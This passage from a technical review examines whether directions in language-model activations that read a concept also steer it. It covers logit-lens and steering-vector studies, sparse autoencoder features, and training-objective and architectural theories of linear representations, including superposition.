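where g(x) is the direction that promotes the capital of x. Without examples, t is near 0 and the model computes no capital, so the lens has nothing to find. Adding a vector that raises t to 1 produces "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan. The vector has no component along either answer, and it must enter the model before the layer that does the lookup.

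The vectors' vocabulary projections fit this account. When Nadaf applied the lens to the function vectors themselves, correct answers made up an average of 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on which of the six models was tested. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy mostly promoted meaningless fragments. The first-letter vector was a partial exception, since it promoted single characters, though not the right ones for particular words.

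In this example, the vector controls the task, t, while the lens measures the answer, g(x). The task itself may be easy to read, because Nadaf's function vectors come from the difference between prompts with and without worked examples, and a linear probe could almost certainly tell those prompts apart. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can produce an answer that wasn't readable beforehand, but not that a concept can be linearly controllable without being linearly decodable.

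### How the count depends on scoring

The contrast between 10 cases and 3 is less clear than it looks. Under Nadaf's stated rule, steering succeeds if its average accuracy over the eight templates exceeds 10%, but the published counts match those obtained by using the accuracy of each task's best template instead. Using the averages in the paper's tables changes the 10 to 9 and the 3 to 8. Three of those 8 are sentiment-reversal tasks, where the lens only had to choose between positive and negative, so guessing would pass a 10% threshold. The recount is approximate because the lens figures also appear to come from the best templates. The tables also contradict Nadaf's claim that steering always did at least as well as the lens. For Spanish translation in base Mistral, the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

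The two scores also define success differently. The lens has to find the first token of the answer immediately, while steering succeeds if the answer appears anywhere in the next few tokens. This difference matters most for first letters, because a single letter is easy to match by accident. If any output containing the letter counts, the reply "the letter" is correct for words that begin with t, h, e, l or r.

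Another result suggests that the scoring also affects capitals. Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of base Llama and found the capital in the top ten for at most 7.8% of countries at any later layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so if the model is about to write "Paris", "Paris" must appear in the top ten. The most likely explanation for the low figure is that the model often wrote the answer a few tokens later, or in a form that the lens score didn't count.

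This complicates Nadaf's proposal that function vectors write the answer into intermediate activations in Mistral, but redirect the computation in Llama and Gemma without leaving anything the lens can read. In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens's accuracy on the colors of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%, while in Llama and Gemma it barely changed the lens's accuracy on the unreadable tasks. Some of this difference may instead come from where and how each model writes its answer.

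Nadaf also trained a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer on the unsteered activations and tested it on new inputs. The probe recovered 5 of the 10 unreadable cases, meaning it beat an identical control probe with shuffled answers by at least five percentage points. For first letters in instruction-tuned Gemma, the correct letter was in the probe's top ten for 91.2% of test examples, compared with 34.6% for the control.

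The test was too weak to support Nadaf's description of the other five cases as invisible to every decoder. Three of them concern the colors of objects, and there were only about eight possible colors. A probe can fit nearly all of them into its top ten, so the control scored at least 88% and the real probe could hardly do better. The nonlinear probe also did worse than the lens on many tasks. For plurals in base Llama, it scored 5.6% and the lens scored 70.0%, probably because most of the plurals in the test never occurred as answers in the probe's training.

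### Where the logit lens predicts steering

Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (April 2026) seems to contradict Nadaf's study. Billa proposes using the logit lens to decide whether and where to steer. For each layer, Billa recorded the share of prompts on which the lens's top-scoring token was correct. The steering vector was the mean activation on prompts with the target answer, such as "Europe", minus the mean on prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the activations on those other prompts and measured the increase in the target answer's probability.

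In each of five models, the lens's best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, across 24 concepts with two possible answers each. Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both lens accuracy and steering effect were close to zero. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Billa also measures steering as a change in probability, which can hide a rise in log-odds when the target is very unlikely.

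Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite pattern, with some answers readable at layers where steering failed. Billa says that at layer 15 of 26, a nonlinear probe recovered over 70% of the answers in five sets of prompts, while the lens recovered none. The detailed results support this for arithmetic, geography and sequences such as the days of the week, but for analogies and word transformations the probe passed 50% only at layers 19 and 20. Steering near the middle of the model had almost no effect on any of the five sets. A vector from London to Paris did nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

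Billa's explanation is that the lens, written as C, is approximately linear:

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d).

Adding d promotes the target if C(d) gives the target's token a high score. For the concept even⇒odd, the lens was fairly accurate, at 27%, but the vector barely promoted "odd" and steering had little effect. The formula leaves out the layers after the intervention, so it is most accurate near the end of the model and can't describe a vector that works by setting off a computation in the later layers.

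### Whether the two studies conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments.

| | Nadaf | Billa |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Prompts with worked examples minus prompts without | Prompts with one answer minus prompts with other answers |
| Intended effect | The correct answer for each input | The same answer for every input |
| Lens score | First answer token among the top ten | Answer token ranked first |
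| Steering score | Answer appears in the generated text | Target's next-token probability rises |
| Layers where steering worked best | Mostly early to middle | Mostly late |

Lens results differ even for a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, Billa's lens gave the correct answer to 68% of geography prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of", at layer 25, while Nadaf's lens found at most 5.6% of capitals. The information was available in the model, but Nadaf's bare prompts rarely elicited it. Without steering, the model answered only 8% of them correctly.

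The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. In Nadaf's experiments, steering worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well, and steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations.

Nadaf's results conflict with Billa's general advice, which is to avoid difference-in-means steering when the lens's best accuracy is below 5% because the effect will be negligible. In Nadaf's tests on base Llama, the lens found an object's color for at most 2.4% of inputs, even counting the top ten tokens, but steering raised average accuracy from 3% to 35.7%. The advice may hold for vectors that promote one answer, but it fails for vectors that induce a task. A direct test would add both kinds of vector at every layer of one model and score them in the same way, which neither study did.

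### Features that detect and features that promote

Sparse autoencoders make the difference between reading and writing explicit, because each feature j has two vectors:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·h + bⱼ) and h ≈ Σ fⱼdⱼ + c,

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and c is a constant vector. The vector eⱼ measures the feature, and dⱼ is what the feature contributes to the activation. Researchers often name a feature after the texts on which fⱼ is high, but this doesn't establish that adding dⱼ makes the model write about the same thing. A feature that detects the word "San" may mainly help the model predict "Francisco".

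*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features, which detect a concept in the text, from output features, which promote it in the model's output. Nadaf cites the paper's finding that a feature is rarely both. A forum post, *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering*, describes a similar split for neuroticism. It ranks features by how well they align with the direction that controlled the behavior. The features that best tracked the trait's numeric value had a median rank of 7,695, compared with 70 for features related to the concept itself.

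The same split could explain the results of Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation*, which tested whether steering vectors contain the features for the concepts they are meant to steer. It covered 950 concepts, four ways of computing the vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. The concept's own feature was among the top 20 in a vector's decomposition at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly more often than chance. Vectors computed by gradient-based training had the largest effects on behavior but were nearly orthogonal to the concept features.

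Shukla's result is evidence against reading a steering vector as a list of named concepts, but weaker evidence that the vectors contain nothing specific to the concept being steered. If the labels mostly identify input features, a vector made of output features would fail the test even if it steered perfectly. An autoencoder can also split one concept among many features, so that none ranks near the top.

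### Readable by which decoder?

"Unreadable" means unreadable by a particular decoder. The logit lens is narrower than a trained linear probe because its weights are fixed unembedding vectors, whereas a probe can learn any direction. If an intermediate layer contains the same information as the final activation but in rotated form, a probe can learn weights rotated to match. The lens may fail to decode this information because it still applies the original unembedding vectors.

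A tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer before applying the unembedding. Nadaf used a restricted version that can only stretch and shift each coordinate, and it recovered only 1 of 14 unreadable cases (this part of the paper counts 14 instead of 10). This version can't undo a rotation, so the result doesn't rule out a rotated representation. Billa used a more general linear correction on Gemma-2-2B, which raised accuracy on geography at layer 22 from 26.0% to 69.8%, so much of what the ordinary lens missed at that layer was linearly decodable.

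Billa also reports that a linear probe scored above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This may be weak evidence that a probe can read what the lens misses, because the groups were very unequal. If the probe had to separate prompts with the target answer from all the others, always guessing "other" would have scored between 88% and 99%, depending on the set of prompts.

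Other decoders account for the later layers. The J-lens, which the forum post *an exploration of the j lens* examines, uses the Jacobian from a layer to the logits, averaged over many contexts. The averaging is meant to cancel effects specific to one context. This could be a drawback for a function vector, because the answer it promotes changes with every input.

Decoders can also produce descriptions in words instead of token scores. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test of whether such a decoder's descriptions reveal steering. The researchers add a vector for each of 58 concepts to the activations of a Qwen model while it processes ordinary documents. The decoder describes the resulting activations, and another language model judges whether the description contains the concept. This test uses steered activations, whereas Nadaf's probes and most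 of the lens results came from unsteered runs.

### Pathways that are normally inactive

A more basic reason a steering direction may be unreadable on ordinary text is that activations never vary along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that interventions can act through such "dormant pathways", separate from where the information appears to be.

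Suppose two coordinates of an activation are (x, y). The coordinate x is 1 for Spanish text and −1 for French, but later layers don't use it. The coordinate y is 0 on all ordinary text, but a positive value would make the model write Spanish. Other coordinates normally determine which language the model writes. Adding (0, 1) then makes the model write Spanish, even though no decoder, linear or nonlinear, could get any information about the language of ordinary text from y.

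A mixture of the two coordinates is more misleading. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 reads the language perfectly, because v·(x, 0) = x/√2. It also passes a patching test. Copying the component along v from a Spanish activation, (1, 0), into a French one, (−1, 0), gives

(−1, 0) + √2 v = (0, 1),

and the model switches to Spanish. The reading comes entirely from x and the effect entirely from y, so v passes both tests without being part of how the model normally chooses a language.

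Removing v from an activation also fails to reveal the problem, because it changes the Spanish activation (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which disturbs y and may change the output. Removing x and y separately does reveal it, since neither removal changes the output on ordinary text. To split v into x and y, a researcher has to know which directions the later layers respond to.

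## What explanations from the training objective predict

Language models learn to predict the next token, and several theories derive linear representations from that task alone. Most of them concern the softmax's two sets of vectors, the embeddings λ and the unembeddings γ. If a theory implies that the unembedding differences for a concept are parallel, it predicts a shared reading vector, since λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) measures the concept in a context x. Parallel embedding differences would instead give a shared writing vector. To predict that a single vector works for both reading and writing, a theory must also imply that the two kinds of difference are aligned with each other.

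### Word vectors and co-occurrence

The earliest theories tried to explain why the word vectors for "king" and "queen" differ in the same way as those for "man" and "woman". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2016) modeled text as generated by a hidden vector that takes a slow random walk through space. Words are more likely to appear when their vectors point in a similar direction to the hidden vector. Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales (2019) based their explanation on paraphrase. They argued that the analogy holds if "king" and "woman" together predict roughly the same neighboring words as "queen" and "man" together.

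The common idea is that dot products between vectors track how often words occur together. In simplified form, suppose each word a has a vector v_a, each neighboring word n has a vector u_n, and training achieves

v_a·u_n ≈ log [p(n | a) / p(n)].

Subtracting the equation for "king" from the one for "queen" gives

(v_queen − v_king)·u_n ≈ log [p(n | queen) / p(n | king)].

If "she" is nine times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also nine times as common near "woman" as near "man", then the vector differences queen − king and woman − man both have a dot product of log 9 with the vector for "she". If the ratios match for every neighboring word and the vectors u_n span the space, the two differences must be equal. In real text, the ratios can match only approximately. For instance, "chess" appears near "king" and "queen" because both are chess pieces, so its ratios for the two pairs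 may differ.

This argument applies to a table with one fixed vector per word. It explains why adding v_woman − v_man to v_king gives a vector near v_queen, but the table has no layers through which an intervention could act. The closest equivalent in a language model is the unembedding matrix, where the argument would support a shared reading vector.

### Concepts, contexts and log-odds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, replace co-occurrence with a model of next-token prediction. It has four premises:

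- There are m hidden concepts with two values each, and they may depend on one another.
- Every combination of values has its own token, so the token determines the value of every concept.
- A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves sex open. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the fixed ones.
- Every token has its own freely adjustable vector, as in a lookup table, and so does every set of fixed values.

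Under the last premise, the analysis doesn't model the transformer itself. This is why Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It is also why their theory covers only the final embeddings and the unembeddings.

Their first theorem assumes that the model has learned matching log-odds. For every pair of words that differ only in sex, and every context x that leaves sex open, it requires

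λ(x)·(γ(female word) − γ(male word)) = log [P(female) / P(male)].

The right-hand side is the same for every pair, so the differences for king/queen and man/woman have the same dot product with every such λ(x). They are therefore equal within the subspace that these embeddings span. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the space, where contexts fix the sex, so that one of the two words has probability zero and the log-odds are infinite.

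The result is weaker than it sounds. The shared direction gives the same reading, the overall log-odds of female against male, in every context the result covers. If both are equally common, that reading is zero and the differences have no component in the subspace, so they are parallel only trivially. Whatever distinguishes "She became the" from "He became the" then lies outside the subspace. The theorem also requires the equation to hold for words that the context rules out. For example, the model must assign the right odds of "woman" against "man" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", even though neither word can follow in this idealized language and the training data don't determine those odds.

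The premise holds most naturally for independent concepts. For a concept that depends directly on n others, Jiang and colleagues prove a looser version, in which the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. A concept that depends directly on three others could thus need eight directions. Jiang and colleagues cite truthfulness as an observed case, because Kenneth Li and colleagues found more than one direction for it. These results concern unembeddings, so matched log-odds predict at most a shared way of reading.

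### Words that never follow

The first theorem leaves out the contexts that matter most, such as those that fix the sex as female. After such a context, the softmax can't give "king" a probability of exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss a little further by making the vectors longer. Jiang and colleagues show that this growth favors a particular direction, an effect known as the implicit bias of gradient descent.

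Let λ₁ be the embedding of a context that fixes only "female", λ₀ that of a context that fixes only "male", and Δ the unembedding difference for one pair of words, such as γ(queen) − γ(king). The theorem uses a simplified loss, which for this pair is

exp(−Δ·λ₁) + exp(Δ·λ₀).

The loss is small when Δ·λ₁ is large and positive and Δ·λ₀ is large and negative, so Δ is in effect a classifier that separates λ₁ from λ₀. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a problem of this kind converges to the max-margin direction, the one that achieves a given separation with the shortest vector. This direction depends only on λ₁ and λ₀, so if those two vectors are fixed, the differences for king/queen, man/woman and every other pair converge to it.

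That still predicts only the direction that reads the concept. For example, let the female context be λ₁ = (1, 3) and the male context be λ₀ = (−1, 1). The shortest Δ with Δ·λ₁ ≥ 1 and Δ·λ₀ ≤ −1 is (1, 0), so all the word pairs point along (1, 0), which is the reading direction. But the displacement from the male context to the female one is λ₁ − λ₀ = (2, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with that direction.

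*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyzes the full next-token loss, again with fixed context embeddings. The same context often occurs many times in a training set with different continuations. After "She is excellent at her role as a", a corpus might contain "doctor", "lawyer" and "mother" at different frequencies, but never "run". If the data allow the loss to approach its lower bound, gradient descent brings the weights in one subspace to finite values that reproduce the observed log-odds among the words that do occur. In the orthogonal subspace, the weights grow without limit along a max-margin direction that separates those words from the ones that never occur.

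Log-odds matching and the max-margin effect can therefore operate at the same time under a realistic loss. However, Thrampoulidis doesn't model concepts, so the result alone doesn't imply that king/queen and man/woman are parallel. The result also makes no prediction about writing vectors, because only the unembedding matrix is trained.

### Training both sides together

A prediction about writing requires embeddings that change during training. The simplest case has one embedding vector u, one unembedding vector v and the loss L = exp(−u·v). A gradient step of size η gives

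u → u + ηLv and v → v + ηLu.

Each vector moves in the direction of the other. Adding and subtracting the two updates gives

u + v → (1 + ηL)(u + v) and u − v → (1 − ηL)(u − v).

The sum of the two vectors grows and their difference shrinks, so they turn towards each other. If they start at u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), their cosine is 0. When the sum has doubled and the difference has halved, they are (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), with a cosine of 0.88. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the cosine converges to 1 unless the vectors start in exactly opposite directions.

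Their joint-training theorem extends this to many word pairs. The loss is the sum of the simplified losses above, and λ₁, λ₀ and all the Δ start out mutually orthogonal and equal in length. By symmetry, all the terms of the loss then stay equal during training, which reduces the problem to the case of two vectors. In the limit, the differences for all word pairs point in the same direction as λ₁ − λ₀.

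The second conclusion, which the earlier results lack, predicts that one vector will both read and write the concept under the ordinary dot product, without a causal inner product to convert between separate reading and writing vectors.

This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that the training objective doesn't single out an inner product, because the extra information comes from the optimizer. The gradient with respect to u is a linear function of displacements, which makes it a reading vector, but gradient descent adds it to u as if it were a displacement. A researcher who steers with a probe's weights relies on the dot product in the same way. In this model, training gradually makes it correct to treat the reading vector as a displacement. In stretched coordinates, the same algorithm would take different steps and could end at a different geometry.

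Jiang and colleagues also derive that, if readers and writers match and some further assumptions hold, unrelated concepts have orthogonal unembedding directions. This is consistent with the ordinary dot product working well on LLaMA-2, but not with it working poorly on Gemma-2B.

The theorem is also far from real training. A transformer computes its embeddings from shared weights, so an update for one context changes the embeddings of many others and doesn't simply add Δ to λ₁. The theorem's loss includes only contexts that fix a single concept. And the directions match exactly only as the vectors become infinitely long, which can't happen in a finite training run.

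### Cosines in simulations and in LLaMA-2

To test how much the simplifications matter, Jiang and colleagues trained embeddings and unembeddings on artificial data with 3 to 7 concepts. They generated random dependencies between the concepts, hid some of the values in each example and trained the model to predict the complete set of values. The vectors had one dimension per concept. The table gives average cosines between vector differences for the same concept.

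| Concepts | Among unembedding differences | Among embedding differences | Between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

The alignment is nearly perfect, even though the simulations violate the theorems' assumptions. The concepts depended on one another, so matched log-odds can't fully explain the alignment. The vectors also couldn't start out orthogonal, because with three concepts, each concept has four word pairs, and these plus two contexts would require six orthogonal vectors in three dimensions. Switching the optimizer to Adam gave similar results, with cosines of at least 0.91.

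Natural languages have no single token for most combinations of concepts. When Jiang and colleagues removed some combinations and contexts from the simulation, alignment weakened much more on the writing side (embeddings) than on the reading side (unembeddings). With 12 concepts, the average cosine was still 0.896 among unembedding differences, but it fell to 0.551 among embedding differences and 0.696 between the two kinds. They suggest that the larger problem may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations created new zero probabilities that disturbed the alignment.

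Alignment in LLaMA-2-7B was much weaker. For languages, Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding differences between translated sentences from books and compared the result with Park and colleagues' unembedding directions for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference was more similar to the directions for the matching concept and other language concepts than to those for unrelated concepts. But Jiang and colleagues compared absolute cosines, which ignore sign, and a vector with the wrong sign would steer the model in the opposite direction.

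A second test used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so weak" and the same sentence with "heavy" in place of "weak". The cosine between embedding and unembedding differences averaged 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, with maximums of 0.161 and 0.081. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between these results and their simulations to the complexity of language, and note that an abstract concept may occupy more than one dimension. They still regard the partial alignment as strong support for the theory. The results do support the predicted tendency, but a cosine of 0.042 corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees, so the vectors are hardly interchangeable.

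The paper uses "steering vector" to mean any difference between the representations of two items that differ in one concept. Its experiments measure cosines between these vectors but never add one to a running model. Adding a matching vector at the final layer would raise the target log-odds by construction, so a useful intervention test would measure side effects on other words or add the vectors at an earlier layer.

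### Properties that all equivalent models share

Linear structure in one model could be an accident of how that model stores what it has learned. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, ask which linear properties must appear in all models that assign the same next-token probabilities. This is a question of identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal vectors.

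The simplest case is a pair of models with vectors of the same length, where the embeddings of one model span the whole space and so do the differences between its unembeddings. If the two models agree on every probability, then

λ(x) = Mλ̃(x) and γ₀(y) = (M⁻¹)ᵀγ̃₀(y)

for a single invertible matrix M, where the tilde marks the second model and γ₀(y) is the unembedding of y minus that of a fixed reference token. Park and colleagues had shown that such a change leaves the probabilities alone. This result, which Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021, establishes that in this case no other change does.

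Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different dimensions and to vectors that don't span the space. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions but all the unembedding differences lie in a plane. The part of an embedding perpendicular to the plane then has no effect on the probabilities. Two equivalent models can differ in that part in any way, even nonlinearly, and only the part that affects the output is determined up to a linear map.

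To cover probes, they consider a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents the question linearly if

λ(s, q) = Aλ(s) + a

for some matrix A and vector a that don't depend on the text. The equation needs to hold only in the directions that matter for the answer. Taking the dot product with γ(yes) − γ(no) gives

λ(s, q)·(γ(yes) − γ(no)) = λ(s)·Aᵀ(γ(yes) − γ(no)) + constant.

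A linear probe on the text alone can therefore recover the odds of "yes" against "no" that the model would give after the question, though the model's answer may be wrong. Marconato and colleagues prove that if this linear relationship holds within the part of the space that affects the output, it holds in every equivalent model. Parallel differences between word pairs also remain parallel in equivalent models, but only within that part of the space.

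For writing, they define a version of steering that changes the answer to one question without changing the answers to others, and they give conditions under which it follows from the same linear relation. But the reading and writing vectors can coincide in one model and differ in an equivalent one, because the matrix M can change the cosine between them, as the change of coordinates did in the example with Spanish and formality. The probabilities a model learns therefore don't require the match that Jiang and colleagues derive, so the match must come from how the model learns.

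*All or None* addresses why linear properties might be so common but does not explain why any model has them. Its theorem applies to models that agree exactly, which separate training runs won't produce. Marconato and colleagues also point out that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the directions with the most variance, although the theory allows large distortions that would hide them. Either the vectors of trained models fill the space, which would rule out such distortions, or something in the optimizer or architecture keeps the distortions small.

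### How concept directions form during training

The results of Jiang and colleagues describe the limit of infinitely long training. In practice, the alignment between a concept's directions can rise, then fall and level off well below 1. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive how this alignment changes throughout training in a simple network.

Their data contain two concepts, shape and color. Let u_red be the mean activation for red squares minus the mean for red circles, and u_blue the same difference for blue objects. They measure linearity by α, the cosine between u_red and u_blue, which is 1 when the concept has a linear representation in Park and colleagues' strict sense. The mean activation of each class is

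overall mean + sS + cC + scI,

where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, c is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and S, C and I are vectors. The interaction vector I separates red squares and blue circles from the other two classes. It follows that u_red = 2(S + I) and u_blue = 2(S − I). The theory assumes that S and I are orthogonal, so

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν = ‖I‖²/‖S‖².

The inputs and the training targets each have a ν of their own. For a linear network with one hidden layer and squared error, whose output weights are always optimal for the current activations, Yang and colleagues show that the hidden layer ends up with

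ν = √(ν_inputs · ν_targets).

Separate labels for shape and color contain no interaction between the two, so ν_targets is 0 and α reaches 1. If ν_inputs is 0.25 and ν_targets is 0.04, the final ν is 0.1 and α is 0.82. Next-token prediction may resemble the second case because its targets are noisier than hand-made labels.

The size of the initial weights affects the path α takes during training but not its final value. With very small initial weights, α quickly approaches 1 and stays near it for a long time, even if its final value is lower. A finite training run could therefore show almost perfect linearity that would disappear with further training.

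For deep linear networks, the theory also predicts that ν changes by a constant factor from each layer to the next, under a further assumption about how the layers share the learning. If ν is 0.25 for the inputs and 0.01 at the last hidden layer, it is 0.05 halfway between them, and α rises from 0.60 for the inputs to 0.90 halfway and 0.98 at the last hidden layer. Small convolutional networks trained on images of colored shapes also had higher α in later layers.

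For reading, a high α means a probe works in new contexts. A shape probe trained on red objects and tested on blue ones has an error rate of about Φ(−kα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and k measures how far apart the blue shapes are relative to the noise. With k = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

In a linear network, adding a vector changes the output by the same amount for every input. If α is 1, u_red and u_blue are identical, so steering with a difference-in-means vector from red objects would also have the right average effect on blue circles. This no longer follows when the layers above are nonlinear. Yang and colleagues test alignment and probe transfer, but not steering.

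Nonlinearities weaken even the prediction about reading. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, two kinds of nonlinearity never strengthen the alignment as activations pass through them, and generally weaken it. With ReLU, clean targets no longer guarantee an α of 1. In an extreme case α approaches −1, so a vector that turns red circles into red squares would turn blue squares into blue circles.

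They removed a related nonlinearity, GELU, from the MLP block just before the final activations in the language model Gemma 4 E2B. α rose for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Probe transfer improved or stayed the same for 17 of the 18, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. This result is encouraging for probes, but it is less clear whether vectors from the altered activations would also steer better, because they would have to work in the unaltered model.

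### Layers before the last

Most of these theories depend on the equation that makes log-odds a linear function of the final embedding λ. For an earlier activation h, the remaining layers compute λ = F(h), and the training objective constrains h only through F. For any invertible function φ, linear or not, replacing h with φ(h) and F with F∘φ⁻¹ leaves every probability unchanged. Since φ could bend a straight line into a curve, the next-token probabilities alone can't guarantee that a concept is linear at an intermediate layer.

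Deep linear networks avoid this problem because none of their layers can apply a nonlinear function. Transformer layers can, yet experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Evan Hernandez and colleagues reported in 2024 that hidden layers also represent some relations between entities by linear maps, much like the one *All or None* assumes for questions. A theory of these layers has to take into account which functions φ the later layers can undo, and that depends on the architecture.

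## What explanations from the architecture predict

The design of a transformer suggests a reason for linear structure in the middle layers, where theories based on the softmax make no prediction. Each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a layer can most easily read a concept if a weighted sum can pick it out. Each layer ends by adding a vector to the stream, so a vector that a researcher adds to control a concept has the same form as a layer's output.

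### Writing by addition, reading through matrices

The picture comes from the 2021 work of Elhage and colleagues on small transformers that contain only attention layers. Suppose an early layer adds W_O z to the residual stream h, where z holds the layer's internal values and W_O its output weights. A later layer with input weights W_I then computes

W_I(h + W_O z) = W_I h + (W_I W_O)z.

The product W_I W_O works like a direct connection between the two layers, however far apart they are. If a researcher adds αv to the stream, the later layer computes

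W_I(h + αv) = W_I h + αW_I v,

and the extra term is the same for every input.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explained in *Toy Models of Superposition* why concepts should be linearly readable. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix, then applies a nonlinearity such as ReLU. If a concept has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it in a single step. Networks can also use nonlinear codes, but decoding them takes several layers, which the researchers expect to be inefficient. Linear codes are therefore likely but not guaranteed.

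The argument for control is weaker, because multiplying by the matrix is only the first step in what a layer does. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(w·h + b) and w·v = 1. Adding αv to h raises the weighted sum by α on every input, but if the sum was −3, the neuron's output stays at zero until α exceeds 3. If w·v = 0, adding v has no effect on the neuron at any strength. Attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so each of a head's input matrices discards most of the dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional stream. A probe can easily decode a concept from a direction that no later layer uses.

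*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, argues that the additive structure guarantees very little. An activation in a transformer is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs, each with weight 1. An activation in a network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with weight 1 for the latest layer and 0 for the rest. In both networks, adding v changes the output of every later layer nonlinearly. The note accepts that steering often works, perhaps because residual connections make it easier to learn functions that pass information along by addition, but argues that steering has to be judged by its results, not by the architecture.

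Residual connections help information persist across layers. In a network without them, layer 6 can transform layer 5's output before any of it reaches layer 20. In a transformer, layer 20 can read layer 5's output directly, so one reading vector may work at many depths. But some neurons may delete information. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which suggests that they subtract what they read. Such a neuron might also subtract a vector that a researcher adds.

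### Normalization and nonlinear layers

A layer in a modern transformer rescales the residual stream activation to a standard size before reading it. Suppose we add a vector v that has length 2 and is perpendicular to the activation. If the activation has length 10, the component along v is 2/√104, or about 0.20, of the new length. If the activation has length 50, it is about 0.04. The same vector therefore has about a fifth of the effect on what the next layer reads when the activation is five times as long.

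Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their 2021 analysis because, apart from a scale that varies with the input, it is a linear step that can be folded into the next matrix. Multiplying an activation by a positive number can't change the sign of w·h, so the scale matters little for reading. It matters more for steering, which is why Yao and colleagues include the size of an intervention among the quantities that need a fixed scale.

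A layer can also use a concept that no linear probe can read from its input. Let x be 1 if an instruction is in Spanish and y be 1 if the text that follows is in Spanish, with 0 for French in both cases. The two languages differ when exactly one of x and y is 1. No weighted sum of x and y separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Yet two neurons are enough to detect the mismatch:

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

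Each neuron reads a weighted sum, as the architectural argument requires, but neither sum is the concept, which is the mismatch |x − y|. The mismatch becomes linearly readable once the layer has written it to the residual stream. So the argument predicts linear readers for the quantities that individual neurons respond to, and these may not be concepts that researchers have named.

Control in this example works in only one direction. A fixed vector can always produce a mismatch, since adding 2 to x raises |x − y| from 0 to 2 in both matching cases and leaves it at 1 or more in the others. No fixed vector can remove the mismatch in both mismatched cases, because x − y would have to rise by 1 where it is −1 and fall by 1 where it is 1.

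### Concepts that share dimensions

Layers also have to share the limited space in the residual stream. In a 50-layer transformer, the MLP layers in the first half alone typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, which means they represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them along overlapping directions.

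They demonstrated this in a network that compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and tries to recover it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When they were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

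The pentagon shows why the nonlinearity matters. Take five unit vectors 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the five readers give

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

When only the first feature is active, a bias of −0.31 and the ReLU reduce every other reading to zero. But if the first and third features are active together, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the second feature's vector. After the bias and ReLU, the only nonzero reading is for the second feature, which is inactive.

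Such errors add little to the training loss if the two features rarely occur together. Steering makes these rare combinations more common because it adds a feature to whatever the context already contains. A vector could therefore detect a concept accurately in ordinary text and still produce a different concept when a researcher adds it to the model's activations.

The toy model can't show whether reading and writing vectors coincide in trained language models, because the network has to use the same matrix W for both. Elhage, Hume and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature. They also say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

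### What an untrained network already provides

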